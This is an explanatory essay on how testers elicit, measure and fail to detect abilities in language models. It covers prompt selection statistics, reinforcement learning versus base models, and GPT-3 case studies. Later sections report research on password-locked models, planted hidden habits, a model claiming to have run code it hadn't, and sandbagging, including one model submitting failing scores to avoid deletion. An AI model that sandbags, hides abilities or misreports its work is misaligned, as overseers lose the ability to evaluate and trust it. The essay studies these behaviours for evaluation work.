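A whole benchmark is harder to pass by luck, but trying many prompts still raises the chance. On 100 four-option questions, a guesser gets 33 or more right about 4% of the time, so a tester who tried only one prompt could reasonably take 33 as a sign of some ability. If the tester tries 20 prompts and the model guesses afresh each time, at least one prompt will reach 33 about 60% of the time. To keep the risk of mistaking guessing for ability below 5%, the tester should require a best score of at least 39. That threshold is a little too strict for a real model, which gives similar answers to similar prompts, so 20 prompts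 amount to fewer than 20 independent tries.

Many of the successes in the GPT-3 debate still clearly count as successes after this correction. A random ordering of five different numbers has a 1 in 120 chance of being correct, so luck can't explain how janus got GPT-3 to sort 76% of such lists.

### What the tester adds

Choosing among a model's answers also supplies information. Picking one of N answers can add up to log₂ N bits, where a bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. A tester who knows the answer to a four-option question and picks it out of 20 samples can add up to 4.3 bits. Specifying that answer takes only 2 bits, so the tester may have supplied all of it. Choosing among AlphaCode's million programs adds at most 20 bits. Specifying a working program takes far more than that, so most of the information must have come from AlphaCode's model.

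A reworded prompt can leak even more, because the tester can put part of the answer into it. The user who got GPT-3 to add up a list had already worked out the steps. Testers can guard against this by finalizing the prompt before they look at the test questions, or by having someone who doesn't know the answers write it.

Even without a leak, choosing a prompt can take a lot of data. Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, complain that researchers who called their tests "few-shot" often used many extra solved examples to choose the prompt. They include the GPT-3 paper in this. To see what happens without the extra examples, they tested nine models on 41 kinds of fact, such as where somebody was born. They had five solved examples and about 12 candidate prompts for each kind, and chose a prompt in two ways:

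- Cross-validation hides one of the five examples, has the model predict it from the other four, and repeats this for each example.
- Minimum description length has the model predict each example from the ones before it, and adds up a penalty that is larger when the model gave the right answer a low probability.

Prompts chosen in these ways scored 5 to 7 points below the best prompt, which the researchers found with a larger set of questions. The chosen prompts closed only 20–40% of the gap between an average prompt and the best one. With the largest GPT-3 model, cross-validation found the best prompt 21% of the time, compared with 9% for a random pick. Some of the gap may be luck, since the researchers seem to have used the same questions to pick the best prompt and to score it.

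The best prompt's score is still good evidence that the model knew those facts, because a prompt like "The birthplace of Dante was" doesn't contain the answer. But the score overstates how well someone with only five examples would do. This supports Marcus and Davis's complaint about finding a good prompt, but it doesn't refute Gwern.

### Answers from memory

A model that saw a test question and its answer during training may repeat the answer without being able to solve a similar problem. If the question is a maths problem, the memorised answer would give a tester false confidence that the model can do maths. This matters less for trivia questions, which test recall.

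The remedy is to use questions that the model can't have seen. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) turned an old Flash game, about sorting robots, into a new programming language and used new puzzles written in it. The game's original solutions existed only as images, so a model could hardly have memorised a program that solves these puzzles.

### How little training counts?

Fine-tuning makes the question harder because, with enough examples, it can teach a model things it didn't know. The Codex definition allows only a little fine-tuning compared with the original training, but the original training used so much data that even a small fraction of that amount could teach the model a lot.

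One way to study this is to start with an ability known to be there. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password, and examined when fine-tuning is enough to bring it back.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose measuring how much a model learns from its training examples instead of counting them. The calculation goes like this:

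1. Before training on an example, record the probability p that the model gives to the correct answer. The answer costs −log₂ p bits, so it costs 1 bit if the model gave it a probability of one half and 3 bits if the model gave it one eighth.
2. Train on that example, move on to the next, and add up the costs.
3. After training, measure the average cost of an answer on new questions. Multiply it by the number of training examples and subtract the result from the total.

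In symbols, the excess description length is

EDL = Σ_i −log₂ p_{i−1}(y_i | x_i) − n·L

where p_{i−1} is the probability from the model after it has trained on the first i − 1 examples, y_i is the correct answer to question x_i, n is the number of examples, and L is the average cost on new questions at the end.

The simplest case is a set of questions with random answers. If there are four possible answers, each takes about 2 bits to encode, so 100 examples take 200 bits. The model may memorise them, but that won't help with new questions, so 100 of those would also take 200 bits. The excess is 200 − 200 = 0, as it should be, because the model has learned nothing that generalises.

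In elicitation, a model can already do a task but has not been shown what the tester wants. Donoway and colleagues give the question "What is 2 + 2?", to which "4", "a simple addition problem" and "2 × 2" could all be correct responses. If the model assigns equal probability to eight readings of the task, and the first example fits only one of them, that example adds 3 bits to the excess and the rest add none. The total is 3 bits whether the tester uses 10 examples or 1,000, so the excess per example falls from 0.3 bits to 0.003.

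Teaching produces a different pattern. Suppose the model has to learn which of four categories each of 100 made-up words belongs to, and every example gives the category of a word drawn at random. The excess is about 0.1 bits per example after 10 examples, 0.6 after 180 and 0.2 after 1,000, by which time the total is about 200 bits. The excess per example rises at first because the first few words hardly help with a test that covers all 100. Donoway and colleagues propose using these patterns to distinguish elicitation from teaching. The excess per example falls from the start in elicitation but may rise first in teaching, and teaching has a much larger total for the same improvement.

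They make one mathematical mistake, though their definition doesn't depend on it. They claim that an answer with little uncertainty of its own can, on average, resolve a lot of uncertainty about the rule. A single surprising answer can do this, but the average reduction in uncertainty about the rule can't exceed the answer's own uncertainty.

Donoway and colleagues also preview experiments on arithmetic and reasoning with models of 1 to 14 billion weights. In the most useful one, they first taught a model a skill such as multiplication, so they knew it was present, and then fine-tuned the model on a task that needed the skill. With the skill already in place, fine-tuning needed to supply roughly 10 to 100 times less information, and the pattern changed from teaching to elicitation. The preview only summarizes these experiments, so it is hard to judge how cleanly the two patterns separate.

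The measure also has no natural cut-off between bringing out an ability and teaching it, and it depends on the training settings. Learning the format of the answers can distort the early part of the curve. So far the measure covers only training on correct answers, whereas developers train reasoning models largely with reinforcement learning.

### Reinforcement learning and the base model

In the usual version of this training, a model writes several answers to a question, software checks them, and the training makes the correct ones more likely. This can raise scores a lot. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked whether the trained models could solve problems that their base models couldn't, and mostly found the opposite.

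The study compared pass@k (the chance of at least one correct answer in k attempts) before and after training. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them on maths, programming and questions about images when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one maths benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised accuracy with one attempt from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 gradually fell.

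Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this, because the programming results showed the same crossover, and passing a set of unit tests by luck is almost impossible. Yue and colleagues also read the base model's reasoning on the 25 hardest school maths problems it solved, and found at least one sound solution to 24 of them. Their evidence that the trained model's reasoning was already likely under the base model is weaker, since it comes from two problems.

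A model trained on a stronger model's written solutions, a method known as distillation, did better than the base model at every number of attempts. Distillation can supply solutions the base model would never have written, while reinforcement learning has to work with the solutions the model writes itself.

One possible objection to pass@k is that it lets the answer key choose among the base model's attempts. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) avoids this by using only the base model's own probabilities. Its method samples whole answers in proportion to the fourth power of their probability, which favours likely answers much more strongly. Lowering the temperature, by contrast, sharpens the probabilities one token at a time. In the earlier example, a model gave Chicago a probability of 0.4, and San Diego and San Francisco 0.3 each. Taking fourth powers of whole answers gives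 Chicago about a 61% chance, while the equivalent low temperature gives it only 16%, because "San" is the more likely first word.

Calculating the probability of every possible answer would be impossible, so the method writes some text, rewrites it from a random point, and decides whether to keep the new version based on how probable the model finds each. It repeats this many times as the answer grows. These are the percentages correct for Qwen2.5-Math-7B:

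| Method | Competition maths | HumanEval | Hard science questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| Karan and Du's sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| Reinforcement learning on maths | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |

On the maths problems, lowering the temperature alone recovered two-thirds of the gain from training. Karan and Du's method recovered most of the rest, but the model had to generate almost nine times as many tokens. Neither method gave the model any answers, so on these tests reinforcement learning seems mostly to have made the model do reliably what it could already do.

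This doesn't carry over to harder problems. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tried the same sampling method on AIME, a difficult school maths competition, and found no consistent gain. Reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of their small Qwen model from 10.0% to 19.3%. Forcing the base model to start with "Alright", as the trained model did, raised its accuracy to 13.2%. That one word produced about a third of the gain from reinforcement learning, and this part of the gain is clearly elicitation.

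They also built a hybrid that used the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed and otherwise sampled from the base model, and it reached 18.4%. The trained model changed only about 4% of the tokens, or roughly 250 in each answer of about 6,200 tokens. The paper's subtitle calls these "a few decisions", but 250 choices are a lot of help, and the result doesn't show that the base model could have made them itself.

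### Problems the starting model never solved

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) replies to Yue and colleagues with a stricter measure, which counts an attempt as successful only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct. On that measure, a trained model with 32 billion weights beat its base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024. Yue and colleagues had read some solutions themselves, and what they found supports the opposite conclusion, but they covered few problems.

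Better evidence comes from tasks that the starting model never solves. On one family of the robot puzzles, a Qwen model with 4 billion weights solved none in 128 attempts at each. Ordinary reinforcement learning also failed, because there were no successes to reward. Sun and colleagues instead began by giving partial credit for each test case that a program passed, then switched to rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 more training steps, the model solved under 1% of the puzzles. Its score then rose sharply, eventually reaching 100% on puzzles it hadn't trained on. This is hard to describe as revealing an ability the model already had, because the partial credit supplied information that the model's own attempts at full solutions could not.

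In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a small model from scratch, so they knew exactly what it had seen. It learned to replace strings of letters with single letters, applying one rule at a time. Reinforcement learning then taught it to combine several rules into one step. On the two hardest levels, the model solved nothing in 1,024 attempts before reinforcement learning, but could solve problems within 16 attempts afterward. A Qwen model learned similar shortcuts for simplifying logic circuits, and in seven of nine cases it correctly applied a shortcut that its training had never required.

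These problems were hard because of a length limit, though. The starting model could do the individual steps, but writing them all out would have taken too many tokens. Training supplied the shortcuts, but with a higher limit the starting model might have reached some of the answers without them.

What the model already knows also matters. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning extended a model's ability to chain sub-problems if the model had already seen some two-part examples. Without those examples, it didn't learn to chain sub-problems at all, even though it could solve each one. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found real gains at 128 attempts only when the training tasks were difficult but not out of reach.

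*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that making a model better at the parts of a task can give it the ability to do the whole task. In Gwern's toy model of multi-step problems, raising a model's success rate on each of ten steps from 50% to 90% raises its chance of solving the whole problem from about one in 1,000 to 35%. Whether that counts as a new ability or a more reliable old one depends on how many attempts the original model is allowed.

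### Where the dispute stood in 2026

The most careful recent comparison mostly supports Yue and colleagues. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 trained models with the models they started from, on maths and physics. Some of the gain came from finishing before the token limit, which accounted for 82% of the change when the limit was tight. On one group of problems where the trained models had done better under a tight limit, they scored 68% and the starting models 44%, but the starting models reached 80% with a much longer limit. Where the starting models already had enough tokens to finish, the trained models mainly gave correct answers more consistently.

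Yang counted a problem as newly solved only if the starting model finished eight attempts and got them all wrong. After subtracting problems that only the starting model solved, these added at most 2.1 points on any of the four test sets. Of 144 physics problems that only the trained model solved, only five (3.5%) still counted as newly solved after Yang sampled more answers or read the solutions. The initial count therefore greatly overstated what training added. But all 20 starting models had already learned from a stronger model's reasoning, which may have left less for reinforcement learning to add.

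Smaller studies found much the same. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), a small model learned to solve 29 school maths problems it had got wrong before training, but the original model could solve all of them within 64 attempts. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that training a 14-billion-weight model raised its single-attempt accuracy by 2.1 points but lowered its pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. *KARL* (2026) is an exception, because its trained search agent did better with two attempts than the original did with 16, though 16 is a small number for testing what the original could do.

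Researchers still disagree. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, calls the question unresolved and warns that test questions in the training data make it harder to settle. But most of the results are compatible. Reinforcement learning on ordinary maths problems mainly helps a model succeed more often on problems it could already sometimes solve, because it can't reward a correct answer that the model never produces. With partial credit, or tasks of gradually increasing difficulty, a model can learn to solve problems that it would otherwise practically never have solved. Most of these experiments used open models with 32 billion weights or fewer, so they are weak evidence about what much longer training adds to the largest commercial models.

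### Reporting a success

Anyone who claims that a model has an ability should report what score guessing would get, how many prompts and samples they tried, who or what chose among them, and whether the chooser had access to the answers. If they fine-tuned the model, they should also describe the training data and the reward. They should then test the chosen method, unchanged, on new questions.

Brockman's retest of GPT-3 on Word in Context does fairly well by this standard. Brockman reported all four results for the original model, not just the best one, which was 60%. Even if Brockman had tried a hundred prompts without saying so, random guessing would produce a best score that high less than once in 10,000 times. But the 60% may be slightly too high, because the best prompt was chosen and scored on the same questions. Running that prompt on a few hundred new pairs of sentences would show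 by how much.

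## Can a test show that an ability is absent?

Brockman needed only one good prompt to show that GPT-3 could tell word senses apart better than chance. If that prompt had failed too, nobody could have concluded that GPT-3 lacked the ability, because an untried prompt might still have worked. GPT-3 accepted up to 2,048 tokens from a vocabulary of about 50,000, so the number of possible full-length prompts has more than 9,600 digits.

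Gwern's argument about presence and absence is logically sound, but it needs a restriction because some of those prompts contain the answer. Greenblatt and colleagues say that a model has a capability if it performs well with some "reasonable" prompt, one that doesn't effectively supply the capability. If the task is to translate French words into English, a prompt that asks the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but one that includes a French–English dictionary isn't. They say absence is difficult to show under this definition, since a hard-to-find prompt might still work. "Difficult" seems more accurate than "impossible", because failed tests can tell us quite a lot.

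### What a hundred failures prove

Suppose a tester runs one prompt 100 times and every answer is wrong. If the true success rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)^100, which equals 5% when p is about 2.95%. If the success rate were higher, the chance of at least one correct answer would be more than 95%, so the tester can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3%. If all n answers are wrong, the limit is roughly 3/n.

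A success rate below the 3% limit can still be enough for an attacker. If a model succeeds 2.95% of the time, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 95% chance of at least one success. A tester would need 598 failures in a row to rule out a rate of one in 200, the rate at which Codex solved the scrambled-letters problem, and about 30,000 in a row to rule out one in 10,000.

The calculation also assumes that the samples are independent. Greedy decoding gives the same answer every time, so 100 runs count as one sample. If the tester asks 100 different questions once each, the limit applies only to the average success rate over questions of that kind. A model that always solves 2% of them and never solves the rest would still fail all 100 about 13% of the time.

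Above all, the limit holds only for the prompt and sampling settings that the tester used. Sclar and colleagues' LLaMA-2 model scored 4.3% with the original prompt and 82.6% when two colons were removed from it. More samples with the original prompt would only have made the 4.3% estimate more precise.

A tester could treat the prompts as a sample too. If 100 people each write a prompt and none of the prompts works, probably fewer than 3% of the prompts that such people write would work. That is close to what Marcus and Davis wanted to know, since they cared about ordinary users. It is a poor guide to what somebody could find by searching hard for the best prompt, because such a search is meant to find rare ones.

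### Failure is still evidence

One objection to Gwern's argument is that it makes claims that a model has an ability unfalsifiable, because anyone who makes such a claim can blame every failure on the prompt.

No amount of testing can strictly refute the claim that some prompt would elicit an ability, but people sensibly give up on such claims all the time. If you search your flat for your keys and don't find them, you haven't proved that they aren't there, but you should probably start looking elsewhere. How confident you should be that they aren't there depends on how well you searched.

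The same reasoning applies to models. Suppose 500 of 1,000 models have some ability, and a test finds the ability 80% of the time when it is there. Of the 500 models that have the ability, 400 pass and 100 fail. The 500 that lack it all fail, assuming none pass by luck. The ability is therefore present in 100 of the 600 models that fail, so a failed test lowers the probability that a model has the ability from 50% to about 17%.

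In general, if the probability before the test is π and the test finds a real ability with probability s, then after a failure the probability is

π(1 − s) / (π(1 − s) + 1 − π)

Here is what that gives for some other values:

| Probability before the test | Test finds it 20% of the time | 80% of the time | 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 2% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 44% | 17% | 5% |
| 90% | 88% | 64% | 31% |

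Sabeti remarks in *GPT-3* that a failure only proves that your prompt didn't work. That is right as a claim about proof, but a failure after thorough testing should still make us doubt that the model has the ability. A careless test should hardly affect our view, which is the useful part of Gwern's complaint about critics who publish the first bad answer they get.

So the conclusion depends almost entirely on the 80% figure, and a tester usually has no good basis for choosing it. Results from 2020 to 2022 suggest that the figure should have been much lower for a test with a single prompt. The first prompts for Word in Context and GSM8K both made models look much less able than they were.

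Repeating a test can also be less informative than it seems. If the probability that a model has an ability starts at 50%, failures on two independent tests that each find the ability 80% of the time would lower it to about 4%. But if one in ten such abilities never appears in response to the kind of prompt the tester writes, and each test finds the rest 89% of the time (again about 80% overall), a second failure lowers the probability only to 10%, and no number of further tests of that kind can lower it below 9%. The tester would therefore learn more from a different kind of method than from another twenty prompts.

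### GPT-3 and parity

The parity of a string of 0s and 1s is whether it contains an odd or even number of 1s. A question on the forum LessWrong, *how well can the gpt architecture solve the parity task*, gave seven examples, including 1101 → 1 and 10101001 → 0. (The person asking wrote that 1 should mean an even number of 1s, but in all seven examples it means an odd number. A prompt that included both the description and the examples would have contradicted itself.)

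Someone who tried the task on GPT-3 put spaces between the digits to rule out uneven tokens as the problem. GPT-3 usually copied the previous line, and it gave 0 and 1 roughly equal probabilities. Gwern, describing what may be the same tests, adds that the split stayed near 50:50 however many examples the prompt contained.

This is much better evidence than a list of wrong answers. Zhao and colleagues could recover many of GPT-3's right answers about film reviews by moving the cut-off. If the probabilities for parity really were even for every string, no new cut-off, lower temperature or vote could have recovered right answers in the same way. The strings were short, the digits were separate tokens and there were plenty of examples. That left a poor prompt as the only remaining one of Gwern's four usual explanations for a bad answer.

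One gap in this evidence is that "near 50:50" seems to be an impression from reading outputs. A model that was right 52% of the time would look the same, and it would take about 2,500 strings to put that score two standard deviations above chance.

The prompt mattered. Another user invented a notation in which GPT-3 evaluated parity on pairs of digits, and reported that it followed the procedure almost perfectly but made some mistakes. Someone else found that telling GPT-3 what parity is wasn't enough. When the prompt also explained how to work it out by counting the 1s, GPT-3 got through the steps fairly well, though with some confusion.

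Steps would help because each one is simple. One way to find the parity of 1101 is to keep a running answer, starting from 0, and switch it whenever the next digit is a 1. The running answer goes 1, 0, 0, 1, so the parity is odd. Each step depends only on the running answer and one new digit, so there are only four cases to learn.

A few mistakes can still ruin the score. If each step goes wrong with probability e, the final answer after n steps is right with probability

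(1 + (1 − 2e)^n) / 2

because two mistakes cancel each other out. With 12 digits and a mistake in 5% of steps, the final answer is right 64% of the time. With mistakes in 10% of steps, it is right only 53% of the time. A tester who marked only the final answers could easily conclude that a model was guessing, even though it got nine steps out of ten right.

The earlier failures were good evidence that GPT-3 couldn't work out parity in a single pass, which the later prompts don't contradict, but poor evidence that nobody could get it to compute parity. The person who answered the LessWrong question had already suggested writing out the steps, but called it "somewhat cheating". That is a fair worry, because a prompt that spells out the procedure is close to Greenblatt and colleagues' dictionary. The user supplied the method and GPT-3 carried it out. It seems that GPT-3 could follow a procedure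 for parity, though not very reliably, and that nobody had shown it could come up with one.

### What would be stronger evidence?

Failed fine-tuning is usually better evidence that an ability is absent than a failed prompt. Training shows the model what the tester wants and might even teach the task, so a model that still can't do it probably had no latent ability. Nye and colleagues' models failed to learn to add long numbers in one pass even after training on many examples, so it's hard to believe that a clever prompt would have worked. But that result covers only direct answers, since the models that wrote out intermediate steps in a scratchpad succeeded.

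Flat probabilities, like those for parity, help to rule out bad sampling and bad cut-offs as explanations for a failure, but they can't rule out knowledge that never reaches the output. Gekhman and colleagues' classifier showed that the model's internal states are worth checking too.

Only a proof can show that an ability is absent under every prompt, and it applies only when its assumptions hold. GPT-3 by itself can't compare the first and last words of a 10,000-token text, because the text is too long for it to process at once. But software can easily get around this limit by passing it just the two ends of the text. Similarly, the theorems about transformers that answer without writing out steps no longer apply once the model can write them out.

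Those theorems don't explain the failure on parity. Parity belongs to TC⁰, the class of problems that the theorems don't rule out for a transformer answering directly. A table of 4,096 answers would cover every string of 12 binary digits. GPT-3 presumably failed because its training hadn't taught it to compute parity, rather than because its design made that impossible.

### Hiding an ability and looking for it

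Researchers can measure how often an elicitation method works by planting an ability in a model, hiding it, and checking whether the method brings it back. Greenblatt and colleagues did this with password-locked models, which they trained to imitate a strong model when the prompt contained a password and a much weaker one when it didn't. In programming, for example, a model with 7 billion weights learned to write code as badly as one with 1 billion unless the prompt contained the password.

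They then tried to recover the hidden performance without using the password. The main tasks were programming, competition maths, finding mistakes in code, and multiple-choice questions from a benchmark called MMLU. A problem counted as solved if a single greedy answer was correct. The results depended heavily on what the tester had to work with:

| What the tester had | What came back |
|---|---|
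| Good solutions to programming or maths problems | Most of the hidden performance, often after training on just one solution |
| Correct answers to multiple-choice questions | Most of it, after a few hundred answers |
| Solutions written by a weaker model | More than the weaker model's own score, but often far less than the hidden performance |
| No solutions, but a way to mark answers | Most of it on programming and finding mistakes, if the locked model was right often enough to start with |
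| A way to mark answers, with a locked model that wrote random tokens | Nothing |

A single solution is very unlikely to have taught a model to program, so these recoveries seem to have brought out an ability the model already had. Training on one locked subject also tended to unlock others, even when each had its own password. But training on a subject that had never been locked did little to unlock the locked ones.

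The method without solutions was a simple form of reinforcement learning. In each of 50 rounds, the model wrote 640 answers and trained on the best 64. This worked badly for maths when the locked model imitated a tiny model that rarely solved a problem, because there were few good answers to reward. Sun and colleagues had the same problem with their robot puzzles.

The poor results with weak solutions matter for real tests, because there may be nobody who can write good solutions for a model that is better than its testers. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that when Anthropic tested Claude 3 in 2024, it trained the model on solutions from an earlier Claude model, which makes a failure in those tests weaker evidence that an ability is absent.

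How similar are these models to ones with naturally hidden abilities? Greenblatt and colleagues list three differences, and I think all of them could make the planted abilities easier to recover:

- A password is a very simple switch, whereas a natural ability might depend on context in complicated ways.
- The weak answers came from a model that had learned to imitate the strong one, which gave reinforcement learning something to build on.
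- The strong model had special training in the task, so the hidden performance may have been unusually close to the surface.

They checked whether it mattered that the lock had been added to a finished model. In a small model that applied simple functions to digits, a lock built in from the start of training could still be removed, but doing so took two to four times as much data.

With prompting, however, abilities locked behind a password may be harder to bring out than those nobody tried to hide. Nobody had trained GPT-3 to hide its ability to do school maths, and "Let's think step by step" was enough to bring much of it out. Ordinary rewording is unlikely to work as well on a model that needs a specific password. Password-locked models also weren't built to resist tricks in the prompt, so Greenblatt and colleagues don't recommend using them to compare prompts.

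### Training a few of the weights

Fine-tuning may teach a model what the tester is looking for. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, try to avoid this by training only a small random share of the weights. If a model already shows a behaviour in some situations, a little training should make it show that behaviour everywhere, while a model without the behaviour should need more. Donoway and colleagues separate elicitation from teaching in a similar way.

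The researchers planted five bad habits, such as leaving out obvious risks or doing only part of a task, each in a separate copy of a model with 8 billion weights. The habit appeared only when the prompt indicated that nobody would review the answers. Each model had a control without the habit. The researchers first tried ten prompting tricks, collecting 100 answers per trick from every model. For five tricks, they wrote the beginning of the model's answer, and for the other five, they had it play a character other than an assistant. No trick made it possible to tell the models with hidden habits from the controls.

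Kane and colleagues then trained every model on 450 blatant examples of the habit in question, changing only 5% of the weights. All five models with a hidden habit learned it faster than their controls. When the researchers instead trained every model on all five habits, without controls, they identified the hidden habit in four of the five models. The method also worked on seven models that another group had built, although Kane and colleagues had chosen them partly because their habits were easy to see.

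Finding five out of five hidden habits does not establish that a method's detection rate is perfect, because the calculation for 100 failures also applies to successes. A method that finds only 55% of hidden habits has a 5% chance of finding all five. If that method finds nothing, a 50% probability that a habit is present falls only to 31%. It would take 14 successes in a row to be 95% confident that a method finds at least 80% of hidden habits.

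Kane and colleagues also tested two habits that nobody had deliberately trained into the models. Gemma 3, an open Google model, tends to express distress after several turns of conversation, and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code that it hasn't run. The researchers' own test prompts didn't bring out the habit in Qwen, and only a large automated search had found prompts that did. When they trained just 5% of the trainable weights, the habit reached 64% of the level that it reached when they trained all of them. The corresponding figure was zero for lashing out in anger and for recommending hard drugs.

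This is encouraging, but the researchers treated anger and drug recommendations as absent partly because the same search had found no prompts that produced them. If the search missed such prompts, the researchers were comparing two hidden behaviors, one of which was harder to elicit.

The share of weights also has to be about right. If it is too small, no model learns anything, and if it is too large, even models that never had the habit learn it. The tester also has to know which habit to look for. The biggest limitation is that these habits are tendencies, not abilities. Any of these models could claim to have run some code, and the question was whether it would. The same detection rates may not apply to a hidden skill such as breaking into computers.

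### Models that fail on purpose

A test can miss an ability because the tester hasn't found the right prompt or training. The model may also sandbag, which means performing below its ability on a test, either by its own strategy or because somebody made it do so. Password-locked models sandbag because researchers made them. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes a model that sandbagged by its own strategy, working out all the correct answers and then submitting a failing score to avoid deletion, although nobody had told it to preserve itself.

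Sandbagging makes failed tests much weaker evidence that an ability is absent. If a model fails on purpose whenever a prompt looks like a test, we learn about as much from 100 failures on 100 such prompts as from one failure.

Access to a model's internals may help testers find hidden abilities. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, gave four open models prompts that encouraged them to answer questions wrongly. They looked for attention heads, the parts of a transformer that draw information from earlier tokens, whose activity had become less connected to that of related heads, and switched off a small share of them. This recovered more of the lost accuracy than switching off random heads did on average, for all four models and for each of four ways of deciding which heads were related.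 When the models were trying to answer correctly, it lowered their accuracy by at most 1.25 points.

But to choose the heads, they had to compare each model's activity when sandbagging with its activity when answering honestly. A tester who can already get honest answers doesn't need the method. The method would be more useful if heads chosen on harmless questions also worked on a hidden ability, where the tester has no honest answers to compare.

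A model can sandbag selectively only if it can recognise a test, and recent models often do. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) says that Anthropic found signs in 43% of its automated behaviour tests that Claude Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice. cheema complains that Anthropic doesn't report how much the behaviour changed, or in which direction, so we can't tell from the figure how often the model hid anything.

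Recognising a test doesn't have to change what a model does. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied how six models working as agents responded to warnings and restrictions. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation was for did change its score, with correct and incorrect descriptions moving the score in opposite directions. All six did worse in the tests than in comparable real use, which is not what you'd expect from models that behave well only when they think someone is watching. These tests measured safe behaviour rather than ability, but testers measuring ability should probably also check what the model takes the test to be about.

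## What did abilities found after release mean for release decisions?

A company deciding whether to release a model has to rely on tests that may have missed some of its abilities. OpenAI's tests of GPT-3 missed many, and outsiders began to find them within weeks. People often cite GPT-3 as evidence that nobody can fully test a model before release. It supports that claim, but less strongly than they tend to suggest.

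### When did people know what GPT-3 could do?

These are the main dates for GPT-3's best-known hidden ability, solving problems in steps:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 2020 | OpenAI publishes the GPT-3 paper |
| 11 June 2020 | OpenAI starts giving selected outsiders access |
| July 2020 | Users get GPT-3 to multiply by having a fictional character work step by step |
| Late 2021 | Nye and colleagues measure the effect of scratchpads on other models |
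| January 2022 | Wei and colleagues publish the chain-of-thought paper |
| May 2022 | Kojima and colleagues publish "Let's think step by step" |

Users found chain-of-thought prompting in July 2020, about two months after the GPT-3 paper. According to *NN Inner Monologue*, GPT-3 enthusiasts discussed the trick widely, and other groups then kept rediscovering it. The chain-of-thought paper came about 20 months after the GPT-3 paper, and most of that time passed between the first sighting and the first careful measurements. Matuschak, in *Chain-of-thought reasoning*, counts 19 months and concludes that people discovered a year and a half late that a public model was much more capable than they had thought, but this does not apply to the users of July 2020.

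No realistic test period is long enough to find an ability that stays hidden for 20 months. But if a crowd of hobbyists finds an ability within a few weeks of release, the developer could probably have found it beforehand by giving similar people early access.

A few shared transcripts are less useful to a developer than a measurement, though, because they can't show whether a trick works nine times in ten or one time in ten. Even the later measurements don't quite settle what the 2020 model could do, because the GPT-3 versions that Wei and colleagues tested had extra training, which may explain some of their success.

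Chen and colleagues say their early investigation of GPT-3 showed that it could also write simple programs, although OpenAI hadn't explicitly trained it to. This ability was interesting enough to start a new project, Codex. They collected its training data in May 2020, so OpenAI had probably noticed the ability before it let outsiders use GPT-3. Yet when they later tested GPT models with up to 12 billion weights on HumanEval, the models solved almost none of the problems.

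Most of Codex's skill must have come from the 100 billion tokens of new data it was trained on, rather than from abilities hidden in GPT-3. Chen and colleagues were surprised to find that starting from a GPT model made training faster but gave no better results than starting from scratch.

In September 2023, users found that a new version of GPT-3.5 played good chess if the prompt looked like the written record of a game. OpenAI's chat models played much worse when people asked them for a move. A sensible move is the natural way to continue a game record, much as a translation was the natural way for GPT-3 to continue a prompt with the labels "French:" and "English:".

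### What did researchers conclude?

Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic argued in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) that large models are predictable on average but not in detail. As developers add data, computing power and weights, a model's average error in predicting text falls along a smooth curve. A company can use the curve to estimate what it will get for its money, but not to predict which specific skills the model will have. They compare this to the weather, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than individual days.

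One of their examples is three-digit addition. GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion weights got less than 1% of the sums right, the 13-billion-weight model got 8%, and the largest got 80%. The scoring may help explain this jump, because steady progress on individual digits can look sudden when a sum counts as correct only if every digit is right. If a model gets each of three digits right 43% of the time, independently, it will get 8% of the sums right. At 93% per digit, it will get 80%.

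The jump in addition ability makes it hard to predict what the next model can do, but anyone with a finished model can test its addition. The harder problem for a release decision is that an ability may stay unknown "until an input happens to be provided that solicits such knowledge".

Ganguli and colleagues gave language models descriptions of people arrested in a Florida county and asked whether they would reoffend. The largest model, with 52 billion weights, was right 63% of the time. COMPAS, a risk score designed for this purpose, was right 66% of the time. When the prompt mentioned race, the model wrongly predicted reoffending 2.21 times as often for Black defendants as for white ones, compared with 1.92 times for COMPAS. Ganguli and colleagues think nobody should use language models for this, and neither system is very accurate. But any customer could have written the same prompt, even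 if the developer had never considered its use in courts.

The 2022 paper "Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models" predicted that companies would release models even though some of their abilities were still unknown, for money, scientific interest and prestige. Among other things, it called for tests that search across prompts for new abilities, since a fixed set of questions can only measure abilities that somebody has already thought of.

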